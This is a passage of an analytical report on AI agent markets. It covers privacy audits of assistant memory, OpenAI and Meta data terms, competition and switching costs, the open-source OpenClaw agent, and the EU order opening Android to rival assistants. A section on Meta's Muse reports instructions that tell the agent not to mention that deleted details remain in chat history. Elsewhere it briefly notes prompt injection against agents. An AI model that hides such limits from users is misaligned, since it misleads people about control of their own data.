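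On average, the memory users could inspect contained about 20% less than the agents had stored. Deleting everything reduced what the agents disclosed, but all five still revealed some details, including ones about health. Jarin and colleagues also cite earlier research on ChatGPT in which users had not asked it to save 96% of the stored memories.

Pasted text can also trigger storage. When the researchers added phrases such as "remember" to pasted text, Copilot stored 25% more sensitive details, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more. A letter from a clinic might easily contain such a phrase, for example "remember to bring a list of your medicines".

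In a separate test with Gemini, stored details leaked to the recipient of an email at a rate of 31.9%. An agent writing to the clinic could likewise mention a condition that has nothing to do with the visit. The test was a proof of concept with deliberately crafted content, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary email. The main audit was also limited, because it used only two invented people and an AI model to judge the answers. But one real leak after deletion would be enough to show that a delete button doesn't work as users expect, and the researchers found leaks in all five products.

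### OpenAI's terms for consumers and businesses

Once data is on a provider's servers, outsiders depend largely on the provider to tell them what happens to it. OpenAI's terms differ by type of account.

| | Free and Go | Plus and Pro | Business and Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | Yes, where available | No | No |
| Training on the user's content | Possible, with an opt-out | Possible, with an opt-out | Not by default |
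| Who decides how long chats stay | User | User | User or employer |
| Access by an employer | No | No | Yes, through the account's administrators |

A business account therefore protects users better from OpenAI than from their employer. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) adds that if someone opens a personal account with a work email address, OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists. OpenAI's terms on training are not entirely consistent. The European policy describes an opt-out, while the help page for its agent refers to Plus and Pro users who have "opted in".

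OpenAI keeps chats until the user deletes them, then normally removes them within 30 days, though removal can take 90 days for the agent's chats, browsing history and screenshots. A screenshot of the clinic's booking page could stay on OpenAI's servers for years if the user never deletes the chat. A limited number of staff and contractors may look at it. Temporary chats create no memories, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

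According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI can use past chats and memory to choose ChatGPT's ads if the user has turned on personalization. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about health or politics, so a chat about cardiology shouldn't lead to one.

Advertisers can also tell OpenAI what a person has bought from them, and PPC Land notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't list the kinds of purchase data involved. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a log of policy changes, OpenAI gave itself permission in May 2026 to share limited personal data with marketing partners so that it can advertise to people on other companies' sites.

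The default setting matters here as it does in search. When the US test began, OpenAI personalized ads unless the user objected, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026). Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a newer arrangement in which OpenAI asks first. In Europe, OpenAI relies on the user's consent.

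### Meta's two assistants

Meta has different advertising rules for Meta AI, its chatbot, and Muse, its agent. Since December 16, 2025, it has used conversations with Meta AI to choose ads and posts in most regions. In Meta's (2025) example, someone who chats about hiking then sees ads for hiking boots. The company excludes health, religion, politics and several other subjects from ad targeting. It combines data only across accounts that the user has linked, so an unlinked WhatsApp account stays separate. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's revised policy also covers what other people tell Meta AI about a user.

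Meta (2026) promises not to share Muse conversations or stored data with its ad systems, and users can opt out of having their data used for training. Each user's agent and data sit on a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud.

An agent platform can collect a lot of data about its users even if it keeps that data from advertisers. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions and found that every hour the agent updates pages about the user and the people in the user's messages. These pages cover people who don't use Muse, and they record disputes and alliances among friends. Muse also tries to infer goals the user hasn't stated and to learn which prompts work best. One example in the instructions reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." The agents remove names from such lessons before sharing them with Meta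 to improve the product.

Users can tell Muse to forget something, but the message in which they first mentioned it may remain in the chat. Muse's instructions tell it not to point this out. Meta didn't dispute TIME's findings and replied that people control how much access Muse gets. Meta does let users open the files in which Muse keeps its notes and instructions, which is more access than Jarin and colleagues found in the products they audited. It also plans a version of Muse encrypted with a key that only the user holds, but this was not yet available as of early October.

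### Prices, politics and court orders

Personalized pricing means charging each buyer according to what the seller thinks that buyer will pay. An agent's provider might know this better than any shop, since a person's mail can reveal a salary or an urgent deadline. Colville warns about such pricing, and the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* gives a similar warning about airline tickets. Both describe what could happen rather than a measured case.

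The harm from personalized prices would also depend on how much each customer is willing to pay. Suppose an evening appointment costs a private clinic $60 to provide, and two patients want one. The first would pay up to $100 and the second up to $130. If the clinic charges both the same price, it earns the most at $100, for a profit of $80. If it knew each patient's limit, it could charge the second $130 and earn $110. But if the second patient would pay $160, the most profitable single price is $160, and the first patient gets no appointment unless the clinic can charge each patient a different price.

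In either case, the clinic can charge the second patient more only if that patient doesn't find a cheaper clinic. A loyal agent would look for one and not reveal the patient's limit. The patient is at risk if the agent reveals the limit, or if its provider earns more by choosing the expensive clinic. OpenAI's promise not to give advertisers chats or memories rules out the first risk for now, at least in its advertising business.

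The use of agents' data for political steering is also feared but undocumented. Colville warns that whoever controls an agent can shape the news its users see. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) explains why personal data could make such steering more effective. Targeted ads rely on statistics about millions of people and have little effect on most individuals, whereas an agent could pick the argument most likely to persuade one person. Muse's notes on nudges show that Meta already collects information that could serve this purpose, but not that it has used the information for politics. OpenAI currently allows no political ads in ChatGPT.

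Access by governments and litigants is much better documented. OpenAI's European policy allows the company to give personal data to authorities when the law requires it, and to keep deleted data longer if it receives a subpoena. Facebook's policy also allows it to share AI conversations with law enforcement. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, although the users had no part in the dispute. Encryption with a key that only the user holds would limit such access, because the provider would have nothing readable to hand over.

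### Does concentration cause surveillance?

The argument that market power weakens privacy has two parts. A company whose users can't easily leave can worsen its privacy terms, much as a monopolist can raise its prices. And a company that owns many services can combine what it learns in each. Kapoor and colleagues add that collecting data makes it harder for users to switch, which protects the company collecting it. Meta fits this account, since more than a billion people a month were using Meta AI when the company announced that it would use their conversations for ads.

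Competition would restrain a provider from collecting more data if enough users would leave to make it unprofitable. Suppose an agent earns $20 a year in advertising from each user, and more intrusive collection would raise this to $24. Ignoring costs, the change is profitable if fewer than a sixth of users leave. A dominant provider might lose 2% of its users and go ahead, while a provider with good rivals might lose 20% and decide against it.

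But people leave over a change only if they notice it. If a quarter of users learned of the change, two-thirds of them would have to leave before the provider lost money. Jarin and colleagues found that agents store details that users can't see, and Muse's instructions tell the agent not to mention a limit on forgetting. Rivals can't win customers by offering better protection against something those customers don't know about.

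Small companies also collect too much. Merlin did not dominate its market when it gathered tax and health data. In the test of 20 chatbots, SeaArt contacted 13 advertising companies in a single session. Small services often depend on outside firms for advertising and analytics, which Google can handle itself. A market with many small agents could therefore spread a person's data among more companies, even if each held less of it.

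Competition can increase data collection in two further ways. A challenger that turns to advertising to cover its running costs has a reason to collect data that makes its ads more relevant. OpenAI introduced ads while competing hard with Google and Meta. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) worried that chatbots might nudge people to disclose facts that make them easier to target. Providers also compete to be useful, and an agent that remembers the husband's work schedule is more useful than one that asks every time.

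There is still a good case for competition, which lets someone who distrusts Google choose an agent that processes more data on the phone or doesn't carry ads. Bologa makes this argument for opening phones to other assistants, but adds that opening a market doesn't by itself limit what companies learn about users. Kapoor and colleagues want agents that users control and run on their own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Such agents would need capable models that the platforms don't own, and a dominant platform could still deny them access to the user's calendar.

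The evidence supports the claim about combining data better than the claim about collection as a whole. A company with a phone operating system, a mailbox and an agent can combine data from more of a person's life than Merlin's developer could, but breaking that company's hold on the market wouldn't stop another product like Merlin from collecting data.

In its price list, OpenAI promises business customers that it won't train its models on their data by default. Consumers who pay for Plus avoid the ads but don't automatically get that promise. Market concentration can't explain the difference, because both groups are buying from the same company. Businesses have lawyers who read the terms, and secrets they would refuse to hand over without such a promise. The Open Markets Institute proposes using business customers' protections as a model for everyone else, which could be done without first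 deciding how many agent providers the market should have.

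## Whether the agent market is open to newcomers

Most of the harms that critics expect from agent platforms, such as high commissions and intrusive data collection, depend on users lacking a better alternative. ICLE argues that competition among AI services has so far kept alternatives available. Critics of Google reply that starting an AI company is much easier than growing one against a rival with its own search engine, browser and phone software. Both sides can find some support in the usage figures, because Gemini gained quickly on ChatGPT until about June 2026 and then lost ground on the web.

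### The case for leaving the market alone

ChatGPT had no operating system, browser or app store behind it when it launched. It still passed a billion monthly users on June 3, 2026, about ten weeks before Gemini, according to *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026).

ICLE argues that OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have got this far if the large technology companies could simply extend their dominance to AI. It also considers network effects among AI models weak. Developers can increasingly train models on smaller datasets and synthetic data, which makes a large company's user data less valuable. Newcomers got computing power by partnering with companies that had it. Even Microsoft began developing its own models only recently, after years of relying on OpenAI.

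Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that by the time Judge Mehta chose remedies in the search case, chatbots had opened up more competition than the lawsuit had.

ChatGPT's search volume suggests that newcomers can gain ground. OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). By contrast, Microsoft's chief executive said in 2023 that Bing had about 3% of the search market after more than a decade of trying. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026) also reports Fry's comparison, but adds that he didn't explain where the Google figure came from and that ChatGPT probably gets many of its search results from Bing.

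ChatGPT has also grown mostly alongside Google. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* puts the overlap between their users at 95%. Google's search revenue rose 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A newcomer can evidently win a very large audience without taking it from the incumbent.

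ICLE also warns against regulating early. Nearly every duty in the DMA is based on something a particular technology company had already done. If the EU extended that approach to agents now, developers would have less freedom to try unusual designs, and the market might keep the form it had when the rules took effect. ICLE accepts that waiting is also a risk, because new gatekeepers may be hard to dislodge later. It also cites the EU's measures to open Android to rival assistants as a reason to worry less about Google's integrated products, so part of its case for restraint relies on existing regulation.

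A bigger weakness is that the evidence comes from chatbots. ChatGPT could grow as a website because answering questions requires little cooperation from other companies, whereas an agent needs access to their services. OpenAI's success shows that people will seek out a good product, but it is weaker evidence of whether other companies will give an agent that access.

### Usage from 2025 to late 2026

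The companies count their users differently, so the table puts their own totals beside a consistent measure, each assistant's share of visits to the seven largest chatbot websites. The marketing agency Momentic compiled these shares in *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), using estimates by the web traffic company Similarweb.

| Assistant | Company's own count | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Apr 2026 | Oct 2026 |
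|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week (Sept 2026) | 76.5% | 73.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | Over 1 billion a month (Oct 2026) | 5.6% | 14.0% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude | – | 1.4% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| Copilot | – | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Meta AI | Over 1 billion a month (2025) | – | – | – | – |

Google's billion counts anyone who opened Gemini at least once in a month, while OpenAI's figure counts people who used ChatGPT in a single week. Momentic leaves out Meta AI and understates Copilot's reach, because people mostly use both inside other products. The Gemini count excludes the Gemini features in Gmail and Docs, and also AI Mode in Google Search, which has more than a billion monthly users.

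Google counted about 400 million monthly Gemini users in May 2025, 750 million in February 2026 and 950 million in July. Gemini's share of web visits peaked at 28.6% in June and then fell four months in a row. Google's count kept rising, though more slowly, so some people may have moved from the website to the phone app.

ChatGPT's website had 6.05 billion visits in October 2026, only 2% fewer than a year earlier. Its share in the table fell because visits to Gemini and Claude grew. These figures show that rivals can attract new use, but not that they can win over people who already depend on ChatGPT.

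### Placement or better models?

The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that wants tougher remedies against Google, sees Gemini's growth as a repeat of the search case. Its *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) reports that Gemini's market share rose from 7% in December 2024 to nearly 30% while Google was paying Samsung for placement. The two figures probably measure different things, since the first matches OpenAI's US estimate and the second is close to Sensor Tower's global one. But Gemini's share of web visits also rose about fivefold between February 2025 and its peak.

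Google released better models during the same period, so the cause is hard to identify. Similarweb's own accounts of the sharp rise in traffic that began in September 2025 differ. *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* notes that the rise coincided with Google pushing Gemini and AI Mode deeper into search. Similarweb's summary of 2025 (2026) names a release of Gemini 2.5 as the main driver. Both things happened, and monthly traffic totals can't show how much each contributed.

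An assistant's apparent size also depends on whether users are counted monthly or daily. Suppose one assistant comes preinstalled on 1,000 phones, and 400 owners try it in a month but only 80 use it on a given day. Another assistant has to be downloaded, and 150 people use it in a month, 75 of them on a given day. The preinstalled assistant is almost three times as large by monthly users but about the same size by daily users.

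Similarweb's app data show a mild version of this pattern. The share of monthly users who return on a given day is highest for ChatGPT, and slightly higher for Claude than for Gemini, although Gemini has many times more users than Claude. According to a forecast in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, 27.4% of US internet users will use Gemini in 2026 and 36.6% will use ChatGPT. Gemini's audience would then be three-quarters the size of ChatGPT's, but in October its website had only about a quarter as many US visits as ChatGPT's. Some of that gap is due to people who use Gemini through Android, but it is also consistent with Google's placement bringing in many occasional users.

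Other evidence suggests that Gemini's users aren't just opening it by accident. Comscore, an audience measurement company, found that Gemini's share of prompts typed into seven assistants in the United States rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, notes that Comscore didn't disclose the size of its panels or the margins of error.

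Microsoft has also placed Copilot across widely used products, which can bring visits quickly but hasn't made Copilot's website a serious competitor. Visits to the site from the United States roughly doubled between February and the spring of 2026, but about two-thirds of those visitors left after seeing one page, and the extra traffic was gone by the summer. Momentic thinks Microsoft was probably sending people there from another product. The OECD.AI team's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* likewise attributes much of Copilot's use to Microsoft's ecosystem.

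Claude's web visits rose more than sixfold in a year with far less help of this kind. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 73.6% of its traffic came directly, typically from people who typed the address or used a bookmark. The share of new users still active after six months rose from 25% to 45%. This is good evidence that a company without a phone or a browser can still grow in 2026. It is weaker evidence about consumers, because many Claude users are programmers and other professionals who choose their tools with unusual care.

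Apple's move to Gemini models could be a cleaner test. Siri keeps the same button on the same phones while the model behind it changes, so a lasting increase in use would have to come mainly from a better product.

### Why growing is harder than starting

Running costs are the clearest obstacle to growth. Serving 100 million people who each give a free agent one complex task a month would cost $360 million a quarter, at EY's estimate of $1.20 per task. Google's parent, Alphabet, had an operating income of $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua, so it could cover that with less than 1% of its profit. A start-up would have to raise over $1.4 billion a year to do the same, in addition to the money it needs for salaries.

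Costs put some pressure on Google too. On October 9, it limited free Gemini accounts to its Flash-Lite model and removed their access to two others. Google gave no reason, but saving money is an obvious possibility. Renting a model has become cheaper. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) produced by its flagship model in May 2026, and $20 for the successor in October. The lower price helps newcomers only if agents don't use up the savings by using more tokens on each task.

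Perplexity's record shows how difficult growth can be after a good start. Visits to its website fell 60% in the year to October 2026, despite its browser and its deals with phone makers. Its phone app did better, with 94% more monthly users in the United States than a year before, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, and the phone deals may have contributed to that. Placement across popular products has produced uneven results for Gemini and Meta AI, whose American app audiences grew by 31% and 435% respectively on the same measure.

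### How an agent becomes hard to leave

A chatbot user who prefers a rival's answers can open another tab, but someone who switches agents has to connect the new one to their accounts and give it the information the old one had. They also lose routines, such as a Friday summary of unpaid bills that took several corrections to get right.

A simple formula shows how this cost can grow:

months to recover the cost of switching = (a + b × m) / g

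Suppose a better agent would save someone 15 minutes a month. Connecting accounts to it takes 60 minutes, and teaching it what the old agent learned takes 5 minutes for each month spent with the old agent. After six months with the old agent, switching takes 90 minutes, which the person would recover in six months. After three years, switching takes four hours, which the person would recover in 16 months, and many people would not bother.

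The formula probably overstates the effort of switching for long-standing users, since old memories become less useful when people change jobs or move house. Memory export tools can reduce b, but they don't reconnect accounts. Someone can also try a new agent on one task, such as travel, and teach it only what that task requires.

The evidence on switching comes almost entirely from chatbots. Perplexity's lost web visits suggest that its users were not tied to its website. The OECD.AI team found that people who use smaller chatbots almost always use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as well. This overlap makes it easier to move from a small chatbot to a large one, but it provides little evidence about the many people who use only ChatGPT. Claude retains users better, but they may stay because they like it or because it holds their history.

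Using several agents is also more trouble than using several chatbots. If a person tells one agent about a new allergy and has another order dinner, the second may order something the person can't eat. Two agents with access to the same calendar can book the same evening twice. The use of several assistants is a reason to doubt that the chatbot market will close to newcomers, but it may become less common as people delegate more.

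### OpenClaw, an agent with interchangeable models

OpenClaw is an open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. In *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, FitzGerald (2026) uses it to argue that lock-in is a design choice. OpenClaw's Gateway program runs on the user's own device, where it stores the agent's memories and manages connections to services such as mail and calendar. When the user asks for a restaurant booking, the Gateway looks up free evenings and dietary preferences and passes them to an AI model, which plans the task.

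OpenClaw can run on Claude, ChatGPT or a model the user has downloaded, and a one-line command switches between them. The memories and connections stay in place, so both a and b in the formula fall almost to zero when only the model changes. OpenClaw keeps its memories in files that people can read, edit and delete, so even someone who leaves OpenClaw can take those files along.

The design also affects privacy. A user can give medical questions to a model on the device and send everything else to a stronger one online. Rotating between providers prevents any one of them from building a complete record, but more companies see some of the user's requests.

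In China, Xiaomi, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI released agents similar to OpenClaw. The chipmaker Nvidia built NemoClaw on OpenClaw's framework and added security and privacy tools. NemoClaw uses Nvidia's models by default but lets users choose others. These releases support ICLE's view that entry is easy and weaken the claim that an agent has to come from the company that makes the model.

OpenClaw's openness also creates risks. Attackers have published malicious add-ons that steal users' data and have exploited the agent through prompt injection. A company that controls the whole product can review add-ons and fix flaws for everyone at once, while OpenClaw's users must do more of this themselves. Many people would reasonably prefer a less flexible agent that someone else keeps safe.

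OpenClaw also can't make other companies grant it access. If the company that runs a phone's operating system or a messaging service refuses, the user's saved memories are of little help. FitzGerald, who previously worked on AI policy at the Open Markets Institute, concludes that projects like this need regulators to secure access before they can become a real alternative. OpenAI has since hired Steinberger. OpenClaw shows that a modular agent is technically possible, but not how many users would choose one over a built-in agent.

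### What would count against each theory

The two theories lead to different expectations about the next few years.

| Event | If the market is open | If the market is closing |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant gets a better position on phones without a better model | Use rises briefly and falls back | Use rises and stays high |
| A better agent appears after people have used another for three years | Many move at least some tasks to it | Few move, even if they think it is better |
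| Companies without a phone system or office software launch agents | Some keep growing in shopping, booking and mail | Most stall or sell to larger companies |
| A leading provider makes its free service worse | Users leave for rivals | Few users leave |

Google's October change is a small example of the last event. Free users lost access to two Gemini models, but Gemini's website had almost exactly as many visits in the week of October 19, after the change, as in the week of October 5, before it. Claude's visits rose 9% over the same period. This fits the closing theory a little better, but two weeks is a short time, and many free users may never have chosen the models they lost.

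Claude's growth and Gemini's decline on the web since June are evidence that Google's distribution has not already decided which company will win, though both trends concern chatbots more than agents. Muse and Dots are too new to show whether people will leave an agent that has managed their mail for years.

The market could also close to newcomers without Google winning it. ICLE accepts that an AI provider might become a gatekeeper even if it owns no other platform, and ChatGPT still gets more than half of web visits to the seven assistants. OpenAI's success is good evidence that the old monopolies don't control the market, but it doesn't guarantee that another newcomer could succeed. If OpenAI could raise merchants' fees or weaken its privacy terms and lose few users, its rise would no longer be a reason to leave the market alone.

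## Rules that open phones to rival assistants

ChatGPT can't use an Android phone the way Google's Gemini can. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give other companies' AI services the same access to Android that its own services have. Around 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. Google has appealed. Apple has kept its new Siri off European iPhones in a dispute over the law behind the order.

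### How the Commission can order access

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to provide interoperability free of charge. This means that other companies' products must be able to work with the hardware and software features that a gatekeeper's designated operating system controls, through the same functions that the gatekeeper's own products use. The gatekeeper may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the system's integrity.

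The article doesn't list the features or specify how well they must work for a rival. The Commission can fill such gaps with a specification decision, a binding statement of how a gatekeeper must meet a DMA duty. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) explains that the Commission has six months to reach a decision and publishes a draft first. The Android proceedings began in January, and the draft followed in April. The European Commission's press release on the final decision, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), adds that this procedure can't lead to fines because it doesn't assess whether the gatekeeper has complied so far. If Google ignored the measures, the Commission would have to open a separate case to punish it.

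### One request and eleven features

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* divides the 11 features that the decision opens into four groups, and a single request could use features from all four. Suppose a woman is cooking, with her phone on the counter and its screen off, when her headphones read out a message from her sister: "When do you land tomorrow?" She says to a rival assistant, "Tell her, and book me a taxi from the airport."

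| Group | Feature | Use in this task | Certificate may be required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Calls the assistant while the message is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword | Wakes the assistant when she speaks its name | No |
| Context | Central access to data that apps store on the phone | Finds the airline's confirmation | Yes |
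| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Connects the sister's question with the flight | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Supplies live sound and screen content | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Sends the reply through the messaging app | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operates the taxi app | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Turns off "do not disturb" so that the driver can call | Yes |
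| Resources | System-level on-device models | Drafts the reply with a model already on the phone | No |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Runs the rival's own small model | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keeps the task going while the screen is off | No |

If Google closed only invocation, the assistant could do everything except hear the request. A phone saves power by letting its main processor sleep while a low-power chip listens for a phrase such as "Hey Google". According to Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper for the think tank Bruegel, other companies haven't been able to use that chip. A rival could listen through the main processor, but if this drew 200 milliwatts, it would use 4.8 watt-hours a day, about a third of a 15 watt-hour battery. More likely, the woman would have to dry her hands and open an app.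 A long press on the home button would be quicker and would also give the assistant the message, so it could identify "her". At present that press opens Gemini or Circle to Search.

Without access to context, the assistant would receive the request but not the flight details. Android keeps data from different apps in a central store called AppSearch, which only the default assistant can search. Only one app can be the default, so anyone who wanted to try a rival on this task would first have to replace Gemini as the default. The decision ends the requirement that an assistant be the default to search this data. It covers only data that the app's developer and the user have chosen to share with assistants, so an airline could still withhold the bookings in its app. Context-aware intelligence lets an assistant offer help before anyone asks. Google's Magic Cue already does this, and could suggest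 the landing time as soon as the sister's message arrived.

If a rival assistant couldn't act in other apps, it could tell the woman when she lands, but she would have to write to her sister and order the taxi herself. Android gives Gemini two ways to act in other apps. App developers can publish tasks such as "send a message" through a system called App Functions, which the assistant calls directly. Google must make eight of its own apps available to rivals in this way, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Messages. If the taxi company has published no tasks, screen automation can open its app in a separate virtual window, read the screen and tap the buttons as a person would. The Commission makes screen automation depend on the user's consent, so a rival assistant might one day operate the Amazon app much as Comet operated Amazon's website. Amazon could still object under its own terms,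 because the decision binds only Google.

Without access to the phone's resources, a rival assistant might start a task and then stall when the phone stopped it from running in the background. It might also be slow, because it would have to wait for a distant server instead of using a small model on the phone. Outside developers can already call Google's on-device model, Gemini Nano, and the decision guarantees them the same performance that Google's services get. They may also install their own models. But equal access can't remove a mismatch between assistants and phones that Scott Morton points out. An assistant built to run locally will work poorly on a cheap phone, while one built for the cloud leaves an expensive phone's hardware idle.

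A rival assistant can still do some tasks without these features. ChatGPT can already search a user's Gmail through an online connection, so it could find the flight and write a reply for her to send. But from the cloud it can't easily reach data that exists only on the phone, such as many text messages, or an app whose owner offers no connection. The decision therefore helps most with hands-free use and tasks that cross several apps.

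### What Google owes its rivals

Google must provide all this free on every Android device, including those that Samsung and other companies make. It can't pass the work on to those manufacturers, and they don't have to add any hardware. Google also has to document the features, let developers test them and share each new function when its own services get it.

Rival assistants' access has to be as effective as Google's own. Google may not add unnecessary steps or require users to make the rival their default assistant. Small obstacles add up. If a fifth of users gave up at each extra warning screen, almost half would be gone after three. In August, a US judge ordered Google to remove similar obstacles to rival app stores.

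Users decide which assistants to install and which features each may use. For example, a user can let ChatGPT listen for its name but deny it access to her messages.

Manufacturers may still preinstall apps, choose the defaults for first start-up and sell those positions, so the decision doesn't guarantee rivals a place on any phone. Google could therefore keep paying Samsung to put Gemini on the side button, within the limits of the US judgment where it applies. A rival that works as well as Gemini still has to persuade people to try it, and experience with search choice screens suggests this may be slow.

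| Date | What Google must have done |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | Published draft certification terms for comment |
| May 1, 2027 | Published the final terms and begun taking applications, each of which gets an answer within four weeks |
| August 1, 2027 | Opened the features, as part of Android 18 |
| August 1, 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own hotwords at once, as part of Android 19 |

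Until the last of these dates, a phone might let only one assistant at a time respond when called by name. Someone who uses Gemini for timers and ChatGPT for travel would have to pick one for voice commands. Most people already have Gemini set up.

### A certificate from a competitor

For five of the features, Google may require proof that an assistant meets standards for privacy, security and integrity, but it can't add commercial conditions. Google will share the certification work with independent bodies.

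*Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), by the competition law scholar Alba Ribera Martínez, argues that the certification scheme gives Google back much of the control the Commission had set out to remove. Google writes the detailed criteria, approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. The five features are also the ones a rival needs most, because they let it understand the user's situation and act on it.

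Some of the criteria are hard to measure. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The reasoning requirement has little to do with safety, since a simple assistant may be safer because it can do less. The requirement could hurt small developers. The Open Home Foundation makes Home Assistant, which controls lights and other household devices. The foundation had complained to the Commission that Google reserved wake words for Gemini, and its *A big win for Android interoperability* welcomes the decision. It won't need a certificate for wake words, but to control other apps it might have to prove that its assistant reasons well enough, or apply through a separate process for services that aren't AI assistants.

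Google may also suspend a certified assistant when it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices could cause immediate harm. Ribera Martínez notes that Google's earlier tools for disabling apps have raised false alarms, and that the decision doesn't say how strong the evidence must be. A quick suspension is still valuable if an attack is spreading, but nobody outside Google has the same power over Gemini.

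The four-week limit for processing applications should prevent the worst delays. Its value depends on whether an assistant needs a new certificate each time its developer changes the model. If a company released a model every two months and waited four weeks for each certificate, its newest model would lack access to Android's restricted features almost half the time.

The Commission was stricter with Apple in March 2025. That specification decision also applied Article 6(7), but to headphones, watches and other devices that connect to an iPhone. The Commission held that a gatekeeper can't choose who benefits from interoperability, and that Apple couldn't exclude a company merely because it didn't trust it, since outsiders can't verify trust. It also interpreted the law's integrity exception as narrower than a general exception for security and privacy. The Android decision allows Google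 to test for integrity, security and privacy.

Ribera Martínez thinks the Commission probably treats AI agents differently from headphones because it considers them riskier. That is a good reason, since faulty headphones can drop a call or leak a conversation, while a faulty agent can spend money and write to everyone in the user's contacts. Some screening makes sense, but Google doesn't have to be the one that approves the certifier.

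### What changed after the draft

Google gained more time and more room for interpretation between April and July.

| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Main deadline | January 1, 2027 | August 1, 2027 |
| Hotwords | January and July 2027 | August 2027, and August 2028 for several assistants at once |
| Who qualifies | General eligibility criteria for AI providers | Certification for five features |
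| Public progress reports | Five kinds, as they fall due | Automatically for only one kind, the final report on each feature |
| Access to hotword detection | Google must create or open an API | Google must provide "the ability to enrol a sound model" |

The Commission dropped less than the number of features might suggest. The draft had 13, and the Commission counts 11 in the final version, while Ribera Martínez counts 12 and considers proactive suggestions gone. But the Commission describes proactive suggestions as part of context-aware intelligence, and access to Google's own apps as part of structured integration. The main loss seems to be a separate right for any app to contribute its own suggestions.

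The change in wording about APIs could make Google's compliance harder to check. A developer can call a published API from outside, measure the response and compare it with what Google promised. If Google only has to provide an "ability", it can choose among several technical routes, some of them harder to find or less stable. The Commission may then have to run its own tests to find out whether ChatGPT wakes as quickly as Gemini. Fewer public reports also make checking harder, because developers who would notice a problem won't see what Google has told the Commission.

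The earlier Apple decision set explicit delay and bandwidth figures for one feature, direct Wi-Fi between devices. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* criticizes the Android draft for listing the technical parts of hotword detection without a comparable performance measure. Although AI services in general may be harder to measure, a tester could measure hotword detection by saying each assistant's name a thousand times in a noisy kitchen and recording how often it woke, how quickly, and how much battery it used.

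### Acting before the market closes

Scott Morton, an economist, wrote in support of the draft. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on a phone loses that phone's users. It then earns less and has fewer conversations to learn from, so it falls further behind Gemini. By the time a court ruled on Google's conduct, the market might have settled on one winner. Google's search monopoly is the precedent. The authorities spent more than a decade on it and, in Scott Morton's view, achieved little.

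The first part of this argument is the strongest, because a block imposed by the operating system is so hard to get around. The prediction that the market will soon tip to Google is weaker, since ChatGPT still leads, though mostly as a chatbot that needs little access to the operating system. Equal access to the phone is worth having even if Google never comes close to a monopoly, because it lets users choose an assistant on its merits.

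Scott Morton also expects the decision to draw AI entrepreneurs to Europe, but a Californian company gets the same access to European phones as one in Paris. The decision therefore seems to give entrepreneurs a reason to sell in Europe rather than to move there. It could still help European start-ups find investors, who would otherwise worry that Google could shut the start-ups out of their home market.

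ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, objected that the draft would turn Google into something like a public utility and weaken the incentive to innovate on Android. For example, suppose a new feature costs €50 million to develop and would earn Google €70 million if Gemini had it first, but only €40 million if every assistant got it on the same day. If Google had to share the feature immediately, it wouldn't build it for Gemini alone. It might still build it to sell more Android phones or earn more from its app store, and rivals might use it to build things Google hadn't thought of. The first evidence of how these effects balance will come only after August 2027.

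### Security and the case for equal tests

Google warned in July that giving outside apps deep permissions would bypass safeguards in the hardware and risk a catastrophe, according to Android Authority's *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (2026). The danger has a sound technical basis, because an assistant that reads messages may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in one of them. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, worked on Comet.

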